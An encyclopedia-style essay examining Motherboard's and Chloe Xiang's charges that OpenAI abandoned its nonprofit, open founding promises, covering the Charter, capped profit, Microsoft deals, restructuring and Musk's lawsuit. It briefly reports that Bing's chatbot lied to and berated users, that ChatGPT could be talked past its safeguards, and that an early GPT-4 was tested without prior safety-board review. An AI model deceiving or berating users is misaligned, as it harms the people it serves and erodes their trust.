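# Motherboard's criticism of OpenAI's turn to closed, for-profit development

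## What OpenAI promised and what Motherboard wrote

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a donor-funded nonprofit research organisation that aimed to develop artificial intelligence for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it opened a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. By early 2023 it was selling access to models whose workings it largely kept secret. Motherboard, the technology section of the magazine and website Vice, published several articles between 2019 and 2023 arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its founding promises. Chloe Xiang's *OpenAI Is Now Everything It Promised Not To Be*, published on 28 February 2023, is the best-known version of the argument.

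The rest of Xiang's headline reads "Corporate, Closed-Source, and For-Profit". "Corporate" refers mainly to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Motherboard uses "closed-source" loosely for code and model weights that OpenAI did not release and methods it did not disclose. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Whether any of this broke a promise depends on what OpenAI had promised, and the original wording is more guarded than most retellings of it.

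### The founding statement

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, signed the announcement. The company's stated goal was to develop AI in whatever way seemed likeliest to help everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders".

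In a single sentence on publication, OpenAI wrote that researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that patents "(if any) will be shared with the world". Only the words about patents are a firm commitment, and OpenAI gave no terms for the sharing. For papers and code, it promised to encourage its staff to publish, which leaves room for a good deal of unpublished work. That promise still means something, because an employer that tells its researchers to keep quiet has plainly broken it.

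The statement does not use the phrase "open source", and OpenAI did not promise to release trained models. People have often remembered it differently. Elon Musk, who initially co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, tweeted in February 2023 that it "was created as an open source" nonprofit (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Other passages express hopes or beliefs. Brockman and Sutskever wanted a leading institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and they were "hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution". They called the outcome uncertain. They wrote that "the goal and the structure are right", but this 2015 judgement of the nonprofit form included no vow to keep it. They also expected "to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies", which critics of OpenAI's corporate partnerships often leave out. Amazon Web Services and Infosys were among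 the original donors.

The software developer Simon Willison collected the mission statements from OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2024. The 2016 statement opens with nearly the same words as the blog post, including the clause about financial return. The US tax authority can use a nonprofit's mission statement to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. In the latest version, from a form released in November 2025, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reported that this version also dropped the word "safely", which had appeared in earlier filings.

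OpenAI said in 2015 that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The nonprofit received far less than that commitment. OpenAI (2024), a later account of the company's dealings with Musk, reported less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It also said that Musk had pushed for the $1 billion figure.

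### The OpenAI Charter

In 2018 OpenAI restated its principles in the OpenAI Charter. The mission it states concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's wording is firmer than the founding statement's because it introduces all its principles with "we commit to the following principles".

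One principle is that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. Humanity cannot readily sue a company, so the phrase works better as a statement of priorities than as a legal guarantee. OpenAI then wrote that it expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could compromise the broad benefit. It also made a more unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

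OpenAI also said in the Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. By 2023 OpenAI was publishing less than it used to, as it had said in 2018 that it expected to.

That defence is only partly right. The Charter cites safety and security as reasons to publish less, but it does not mention revenue or rivals. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it cited both safety and "the competitive landscape", and the Charter had not warned that competition might be a reason.

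Altman published a successor to these principles, called "Our Principles", on 26 April 2026, according to the blog post *From “Benefit Humanity” to “Trade Off Empowerment”* (2026). The website Demystify compared the two documents and found that the new one contains neither the fiduciary duty to humanity nor the commitment to stop competing, and that mentions of AGI fell from 12 to 2.

### Xiang's argument

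Xiang is a writer, photographer and artist, and the founding editor-in-chief of *Keke Magazine*. "Planning for AGI and beyond", a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, prompted the article. In the post, published the previous Friday, 24 February 2023, Altman wrote that AGI could "give everyone incredible new capabilities" and that the "future of humanity should be determined by humanity". Xiang read the post as an argument that AI development should never stop, and took the second quotation to refer to OpenAI, though it names no company.

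The article opens by presenting OpenAI as big business. ChatGPT and a Microsoft partnership worth billions had pushed Google and Amazon to hurry AI into their products, and OpenAI was working with the consultancy Bain to bring its technology to Coca-Cola. Xiang then quotes the founding statement's lines on financial return, publication and patents. Xiang draws the article's thesis from this contrast, arguing that OpenAI is now "neither transparent nor driven by positive human impact" and is instead powered by speed and profit. Xiang adds that the technology will automate some work at employees' expense.

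To explain how this happened, Xiang picks out a series of turning points:

- OpenAI starts with open research and no fixed end. Brockman tells *The New Yorker* that the goal is "a little vague".
- In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI announces that it will need substantial resources.
- In March 2019 it adopts a "capped profit" structure, in which investors can earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and Microsoft's $1 billion follows.
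- The same year it announces a language model, GPT-2, holds it back over fears of misuse, and later releases it.
- In 2020 it licenses the next model, GPT-3, to Microsoft, and outsiders get access only through OpenAI's own services.

Xiang attributes OpenAI's search for capital to its early vagueness but offers no evidence for the link. OpenAI (2019) gave a different explanation when it announced its capped-profit structure. It wrote that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Xiang's article doesn't mention this explanation and suggests only that OpenAI probably wanted to compete with companies like Google.

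Xiang's account of OpenAI's internal workings relies on Karen Hao, a journalist who spent three days at the company's office and published her report in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. Hao found a gap between what OpenAI professed in public and "how it operates behind closed doors". She wrote that competition and the pressure for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised her report as showing a company buckling under its own ambition. Xiang also cites Hao's reporting that OpenAI was telling employees to keep quiet about their work, and that Miles Brundage, who worked on policy there, wanted the GPT-2 release presented as a success story.

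This is the strongest material in the article because it concerns conduct as well as documents, and an instruction to keep quiet contradicts the promise to encourage publication. It was also three years old by February 2023. Hao has since made a much larger case in a book on OpenAI. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of the book for *The Nation*, describes its thesis as the creation of a global force to rival the colonial powers.

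In the last part of the article, Xiang cites two prominent critics of large language models who had attacked Altman's post on Twitter. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, complained that OpenAI could not offer one consistent definition of AGI. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused OpenAI's leaders of avoiding actual problems because solving them would mean giving up power. Xiang then lists faults in the products: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had lied to users and berated them, and people could easily persuade ChatGPT to ignore its safeguards. Xiang writes that nobody can say why because OpenAI has not shared the code, but concedes in the same sentence that OpenAI itself probably does not fully understand its model, which weakens the point. Publishing the code would help outside researchers investigate the behaviour, but it would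 hardly settle the matter if the people with complete access cannot explain it.

Xiang ends by asking whether OpenAI will develop AGI openly and without a profit motive or rush it out for "a big payday", and says readers should consider whether the company deserves the trust it asks of the public. OpenAI did not respond to Xiang's request for comment, so the article contains no defence beyond what the company had already published.

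### Reporting and synthesis

Apart from that request, the article shows no original reporting. Every quotation comes from OpenAI's documents, another publication or Twitter. A synthesis can still be useful, and readers can check this one against the originals, but it adds no new facts about OpenAI. Its value depends on how fairly Xiang used the existing material.

Xiang mostly quotes the founding statement accurately and keeps the word "encouraged". But elsewhere the article says OpenAI was founded on commitments that included "freely sharing code it develops", which turns encouragement of researchers into a duty of the organisation. Xiang also lists the investors Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman among the founders, but OpenAI named both as donors, and its founding members were engineers and scientists. This error makes OpenAI's later turn to investors look more consistent with its origins than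 the founding statement supports.

Xiang quotes the Charter selectively. She includes the sentence about substantial resources but stops before the promise to minimise conflicts of interest, which would have helped her case. She also omits the warning about reduced publishing, which would have weakened it.

The argument was not new either. In a *Fortune* article published days after Microsoft's investment in July 2019, Kahn (2019) contrasted the founding statement with "a very different OpenAI" backed by a giant corporation. Musk had already used "closed source" and "maximum-profit" together in a February 2023 tweet, and Xiang cites him among the critics. Xiang's contribution was to join the complaints into one history when ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous.

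Motherboard published related articles before and after:

- *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit*, from the week of 11 March 2019, in which Vice reported the capped-profit structure and doubted that venture capitalists would better humanity.
- Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, which Arizona State University listed on 16 March 2023, on researchers' objections to the missing technical details.

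The GPT-4 article contains original reporting. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University spoke to Motherboard for it.

### Reception

Xiang's article circulated widely among technology readers. A thread about it on Slashdot, a technology forum, drew 115 comments, and Michael Tsai's *OpenAI Is Today Unrecognizable* (2023) quoted excerpts after the article had surfaced on Hacker News, another forum. The blogger Jason Kottke saw hypocrisy and concluded that people should stop believing "hardcore capitalists" who make such promises. A more forgiving reading is that OpenAI discovered what its research would cost and changed its structure to pay for it. OpenAI has consistently argued this, writing in its 2024 account of the founding that building AGI "will require far more resources than we'd initially imagined". Sutskever similarly described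 the secrecy around GPT-4 as "a maturation of the field" from a competitive standpoint. Such pragmatism explains why OpenAI changed course, but it does not show that the new course was compatible with the founders' promises.

### Motherboard after 2023

Vice Media, Motherboard's owner, filed for bankruptcy on 15 May 2023, less than three months after Xiang's article. A consortium led by Fortress Investment Group bought it for $350 million. Jason Koebler, Motherboard's editor-in-chief, quit that summer and in August started 404 Media with three Motherboard colleagues, Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox and Emanuel Maiberg. The four own the publication and write for it, and Koebler told the Columbia Journalism Review that this gave him a sense of agency he had never had before. They told readers it was "not Motherboard 2.0", TheWrap reported at the launch.

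In February 2024 Vice's chief executive, Bruce Dixon, told staff that the company would stop publishing on its website and lay off several hundred people, according to Fortune's *Vice Media, once valued at $5.7 billion, is shutting down Vice.com* (2024). Three months later Vice announced a joint venture with Savage Ventures, a Nashville company, to revive several Vice titles. Axios' *Vice Media partners with Savage Ventures to relaunch digital brands* (2024) listed Motherboard among them. In 2026 the menu on Vice's website has a Tech section but does not include Motherboard.

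## The charge that OpenAI gave up its nonprofit purpose for profit

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would raise money through a new for-profit company. Motherboard responded within days with *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit*, a short article that mostly paraphrases the announcement. It ends with the objection that Motherboard returned to in 2023: "we've never been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity".

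Motherboard supported this with the backers' careers. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a startup investor that had funded more than 1,400 companies. Musk had put billions into SpaceX and Tesla, and Thiel had backed the data-mining company Palantir. Motherboard wrote that with people like these behind OpenAI, the turn to profit was no surprise. Their careers alone are thin evidence of what they would do with OpenAI, because the same people had earlier chosen to back a nonprofit that could pay them nothing. OpenAI also named two of its new investors, and only one, Khosla Ventures, was a venture firm. The other was Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation.

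The objection is stronger as a claim about incentives. Investors with a stake in a company's returns will press it to earn money, even when that conflicts with benefiting the public. Xiang moved towards this version in 2023, citing the earlier article and writing that it was "incredibly difficult to believe" that venture capitalists could save humanity "when their main goal is profit". OpenAI answered that it had designed the company to limit how much pressure investors could apply. Neither Motherboard article examined that design beyond the limit on returns.

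### How the capped profit worked

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner is in charge and limited partners have a financial stake but little say in management. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. Motherboard wrote that the nonprofit would "own" the partnership, which is imprecise because the nonprofit's board controlled the company but other people held much of the financial interest in it.

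OpenAI listed several protections for its mission in the announcement. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

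OpenAI agreed in advance with each limited partner on a cap on returns. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

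The cap did nothing until an investment had grown a hundredfold. Below that level, investors had the same reason to want revenue as in any other startup, so Motherboard's sarcasm about "extremely modest" caps was fair. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and most of the money would then go to the nonprofit.

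OpenAI also wrote in the 2019 announcement that it would be most valuable if it worked only on new AI technologies and left commercial products alone. It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. It left itself some room by introducing the remark about commercial products with the word "today", but only a year later, in 2020, it began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets outsiders use a model while its owner keeps the model itself. Xiang quotes OpenAI's explanation that commercialising the technology helped pay for its research, but does not compare it with the 2019 plan. That comparison would have helped her case more than anything in the founders' careers.

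### Whether OpenAI stopped being a nonprofit

Xiang wrote that by March 2019 OpenAI had "shed its non-profit status". This is legally wrong, because the nonprofit continued to exist and its board governed the partnership. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023), published the same month as Xiang's article, drew on tax filings indicating that the nonprofit had kept control of all its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars, and had put none of the money into setting up the commercial businesses. TechCrunch was responding to Musk, who had tweeted a ChatGPT conversation suggesting that using the nonprofit's resources in that way would have been illegal.

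Xiang's phrase is more accurate about where the work was done. OpenAI LP took on most of the staff, about 100 people working on AI capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit governed the partnership and otherwise ran only educational programmes and some policy initiatives. OpenAI announced that the name "OpenAI" would from then on refer to the partnership. The research organisation that the founders had described in 2015 was now mostly a for-profit company under a nonprofit board, and the value of the nonprofit structure depended on what that board could do.

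### Whether OpenAI needed the money

OpenAI said it created the capped profit because it needed billions of dollars and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise the money while serving its mission. It also wanted to offer employees the kind of equity they could get at a startup. Its later fundraising bears out the need for billions, and donors seem unlikely to have given such sums. The nonprofit's donors had given well under $200 million in all. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a single funding round of $122 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank.

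The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote a cautious assessment, *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the day after the 2019 announcement, but chose not to share it widely at the time. His reaction was roughly "ehhhhhhhhh, okay". He reasoned that if AGI might arrive soon and would take enormous computing power, OpenAI had to raise money to have any influence over it, and that the profit caps and the nonprofit board were attempts to limit the damage. Irpan then put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%, but he thought that reasonable people could expect it within a decade and that many of them worked at OpenAI.

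Irpan also noticed that OpenAI's defenders kept explaining an argument that its critics already understood. The critics doubted that OpenAI believed the argument and thought it talked about AGI to disguise an effort to stay solvent, so more explanation was not going to change their minds. Irpan pointed out that outsiders had no obligation to take a company at its word.

He also set out the critics' practical questions about what would prevent further slides towards profit and how anyone could know that the 100-times cap would not become 1,000 times. These were better questions than Motherboard's because they concerned whether the protections would last. OpenAI had written in its announcement that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

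### The dismissal of Altman

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been consistently candid with the board and that it had lost confidence in him. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had led internal complaints about his conduct and his handling of safety and commercialisation. OpenAI reinstated him on 22 November after employees and investors pressed for his return.

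Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that OpenAI, though still a nonprofit, was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". That goes too far, because the board's public complaint was about candour and the dispute was not simply a choice between the mission and money. Employees may also have sincerely thought the board had behaved badly.

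The episode does support Motherboard's point about incentives. Investors and employees, the two groups with a financial stake in the company, together reversed the board's most important decision within five days. They had signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their returns, but the board could not run the company without their cooperation.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to go further and end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Jennings could therefore act on humanity's behalf to uphold the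 duty OpenAI described in its Charter, although humanity could not bring a case itself.

Twelve former employees objected to the plan in a court brief in April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used the Charter as a smokescreen to attract idealistic staff. On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted the change.

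OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the new company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%.

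OpenAI removed the caps, so every owner now has ordinary stock whose value can rise with the company's without limit. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received a fixed share of the whole company.

Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that capped investors and employees could have received in total, and let V be the total value to be shared. Under a simplified version of the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would get nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. With 26% of the stock, it gets 0.26V. The stock is worth more to the nonprofit if V is below about 1.35 times C, and the old terms would have paid more if V is above that. If V reached ten times C, the nonprofit would have received 90% of the total under the caps, compared with 26% now.

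In 2019, OpenAI itself forecast value far above the caps. If that forecast is right, the nonprofit made a bad trade. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, had warned that lifting the caps retroactively would in effect transfer billions from the nonprofit to investors. The Foundation did get some protection from a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity".

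The nonprofit did better on control. The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Jennings made these commitments conditions of her decision not to object.

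In 2019, OpenAI promised that the partnership's duty to the Charter would come before investors' returns on every question. In OpenAI Group, the strict rule covers only safety and security, and directors can weigh the owners' interests in other decisions, such as what to charge or which products to build. The boards of the Foundation and the company also overlap almost completely. At closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was to sit on both boards, and a second director was to leave the company's board within a year while staying on the Foundation's.

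Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman does not fully support either side, since the board did act but could not keep him out. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, was more favourable in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first proposal, and counted 20 concessions to the two attorneys general.

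OpenAI has since become more like an ordinary large company. The March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, and by May it was preparing to list its shares. The Foundation's stake has fallen to about 22.5%, worth roughly $190 billion at that valuation. OpenAI lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025, but its owners can gain from a rising share price long before the company makes a profit. OpenAI can hardly still describe itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as it did in 2015.

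### Musk's lawsuit

Musk took much the same charge to court. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, that August. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit he had helped to fund. He had given it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, and later asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

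OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had come without conditions and that the company had restructured to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. According to The Ringer (2026), the time limits were two and three years for the two remaining claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

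The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) pointed out that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and neither side can cite the result as proof. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Such time limits generally run from when claimants knew, or should have known, about the harm. Motherboard had reported the creation of the for-profit company in March 2019, almost five years before Musk first sued.

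Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit xAI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI also argued in its defence that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to create a rival. The jury did not reach that defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. In a separate case, two of Musk's companies settled their antitrust claims against Apple but kept suing OpenAI, Katz (2026) reported in September in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*.

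Musk's motives are a reason to give his testimony less weight, but they do not make the charge false. The former employees and Public Citizen made similar criticisms without owning a rival AI company. Xiang cited Musk as a critic in February 2023, before he had announced xAI, so she can't be faulted for leaving out his conflict of interest.

### AGI and hype

Both Motherboard articles also say that OpenAI's talk of AGI was hype that served its finances. In 2019 Motherboard cited unnamed experts who regarded AGI as "a conceptual myth" and predicted that excitement about AI would help OpenAI financially. It mentioned a survey which found that 40% of European "AI companies" did not use AI, though it conceded that OpenAI did work on AI. In 2023 Xiang wrote that human-level AI was "not close to existing" and that many people doubted it would ever exist.

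Xiang placed this doubt near tweets by Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, but neither woman said in her tweet that AGI is impossible. Gebru's complaint about OpenAI's shifting definitions also bears on profit, because OpenAI had put off the question of how to make a return until it had built AGI. Without a settled definition of AGI, nobody outside the company could tell when it had done so. Bender accused OpenAI's leaders of wanting to believe themselves gods who could create a superintelligence and align it with humanity. She was criticizing their self-image and their power, and her criticism would apply even if they succeeded.

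The financial part of the argument has held up fairly well. Merchant (2024) developed it at length in *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, describing a company that marketed AGI while it shipped commercial AI products. A prospect as large as AGI plainly helps to attract investors. That does not make the prospect false or OpenAI insincere, since a company that believed in AGI would tell investors much the same things as one that did not.

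Motherboard's doubts about the technology have held up badly. In 2019 it wrote that OpenAI had made no "paradigm-shifting breakthroughs" and that its systems had beaten people at the video game Dota 2 "by basically cheating". In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by its AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof uses a completely new construction. A mathematical proof does not meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But it goes far beyond what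 Motherboard thought OpenAI could do, and it makes the flat dismissal of AGI as a myth very hard to defend.

The charge about profit would apply even if AGI were impossible, because OpenAI promised to work free of financial pressure and then took on investors who expected a return. The charge is more serious if AGI is possible, because there is far more money to divide and a company in a hurry could do more harm. The 2019 cap on investors' returns mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, and OpenAI gave it up in 2025, when such success had come to seem more plausible.

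## The charge that OpenAI became tied to Microsoft

Much of the money OpenAI raised after 2019 came from Microsoft, the company Xiang mainly meant by "corporate". Xiang cites Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, its licence to GPT-3 and a later "multi-billion-dollar" partnership. In March 2023 Vice added that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had used GPT-4 before the model's public release, and that Microsoft had cut a team working on AI ethics.

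OpenAI said in 2015 that it expected to work with companies, so a partnership did not in itself break a promise. The charge has merit if Microsoft gained enough influence to change what OpenAI did. Whether it did depends largely on the contract terms, which neither article examines.

### The investments of 2019 and 2021

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Microsoft started working with OpenAI in 2016. By 2019 each company had something the other wanted. Microsoft was building a large cluster of specialised chips, and OpenAI was spending heavily on that kind of computing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was keen to show that his company could compete in AI, and OpenAI was good at impressive demonstrations. Altman flew to Seattle several times to show Nadella OpenAI's models, and the companies announced a deal in July 2019.

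In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) reported the terms of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Brockman said that Microsoft held a "significant but not majority" stake in the for-profit company and had a right, so far unused, to a seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI would run its research on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, so some of the cash was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for commercialising any OpenAI technology short of AGI. OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

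Brockman saw no contradiction with the founding philosophy because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026, in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that the 2019 agreement also let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. That provision is harder to reconcile with the OpenAI Charter, which committed OpenAI to help a rival that was close to AGI. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had asked Altman to preserve that commitment. Amodei discovered the provision as the deal was closing and recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". Altman denied at the time that the provision existed, and now says he does not remember the exchange.

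Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief competitors, and the 80% figure is rhetoric. OpenAI could also have stopped competing with a rival without merging with it. Even so, a merger veto would be more damaging than anything Motherboard published about Microsoft, because it would have given a commercial partner power over a commitment OpenAI had made only a year earlier.

Microsoft invested again in 2021. OpenAI later confirmed the year but gave no amount. It was probably the $2 billion investment that Fortune uncovered in January 2023.

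### What "exclusive" meant for GPT-3

Xiang puts "exclusively" in quotation marks when describing Microsoft's 2020 licence, then writes that the public could use GPT-3 through an API. She doesn't explain how both could be true. The exclusivity applied to the underlying model, which only Microsoft was licensed to adapt and build into its own software. API customers depended on the model's owner, who could set the price, watch for misuse and cut them off.

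By January 2023 Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology in Power Apps, its software for building mobile apps, and in GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It also offered the models to its cloud customers. Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, could not establish how much of the revenue from those customers reached OpenAI.

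The public could therefore still use GPT-3, but the licence prevented other companies from running the model themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the founders' belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

### The deal of January 2023

On 23 January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. Microsoft would spend more on the supercomputers that OpenAI used to train all its models. Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's research, products and API.

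The companies did not publish the financial terms, and press accounts conflict. The investment was worth up to $10 billion, and it was unclear beforehand whether that was all cash or included computing services. Mathews and Kahn cited a report by the news site Semafor that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and then hold a 49% stake. *AI Powers Strengthen Ties*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the same Semafor report but gives the share as 75% of revenue rather than profits.

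A share of revenue and a share of profit are very different for a company that loses money. OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. A 75% share of that revenue would be about $22 million, while the same share of its profit would be nothing.

Kahn's 2023 article is the best guide because it draws on deal documents. Under the terms it describes, once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it had earned back its total investment of $13 billion. Its share would then fall to 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also receive 49%, up to about $150 billion. Once everyone had reached these limits, their shares would revert to the nonprofit. By this account, Microsoft's 49% was a temporary claim on profits, not permanent ownership of half the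 company.

The "temporary" arrangement could have lasted a very long time. Leaving the first investors aside, OpenAI would have needed about $17 billion in profits to repay Microsoft's $13 billion, and roughly $188 billion more for Microsoft to receive its $92 billion. Kahn wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft". His article, published five weeks before Xiang's, would have supported her argument far better than the phrase "multi-billion-dollar" does.

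### The race with Google

Xiang blames both ChatGPT and the Microsoft partnership for the rush at Google and Amazon. Google was first alarmed by ChatGPT itself, and its managers reportedly declared a "code red" and planned 20 new AI products. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had held it back for fear of damaging its reputation. It now meant to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

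Microsoft made the threat more serious because it owned a search engine, Bing. Google had earned $120 billion in revenue from search in the first nine months of 2022. Bing had only about 3% of the market, so Microsoft had much less to lose from an unreliable chatbot. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

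OpenAI's founders had always meant to compete with Google because they feared it would monopolise AGI. But they had also promised in the Charter to stop competing in some circumstances, and a contest that made Google less cautious was an odd result for an organisation that had made that promise.

### Bing's early use of GPT-4

Motherboard wrote in March 2023 that Bing "had been using GPT-4 since November 2022". Microsoft had confirmed its use only from early February. GeekWire reported that, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had tried the new Bing "in the last five weeks" had used an early version of the model.

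Some evidence pointed to an earlier date. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, reported that Microsoft also said Sydney ran on "earlier models", which left it unclear whether GPT-4 was one of them.

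Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose (2024) of *The New York Times* that he had heard of tests in India in 2022 for which Microsoft had not obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI had established this joint board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. In June 2024, after the article appeared, he said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

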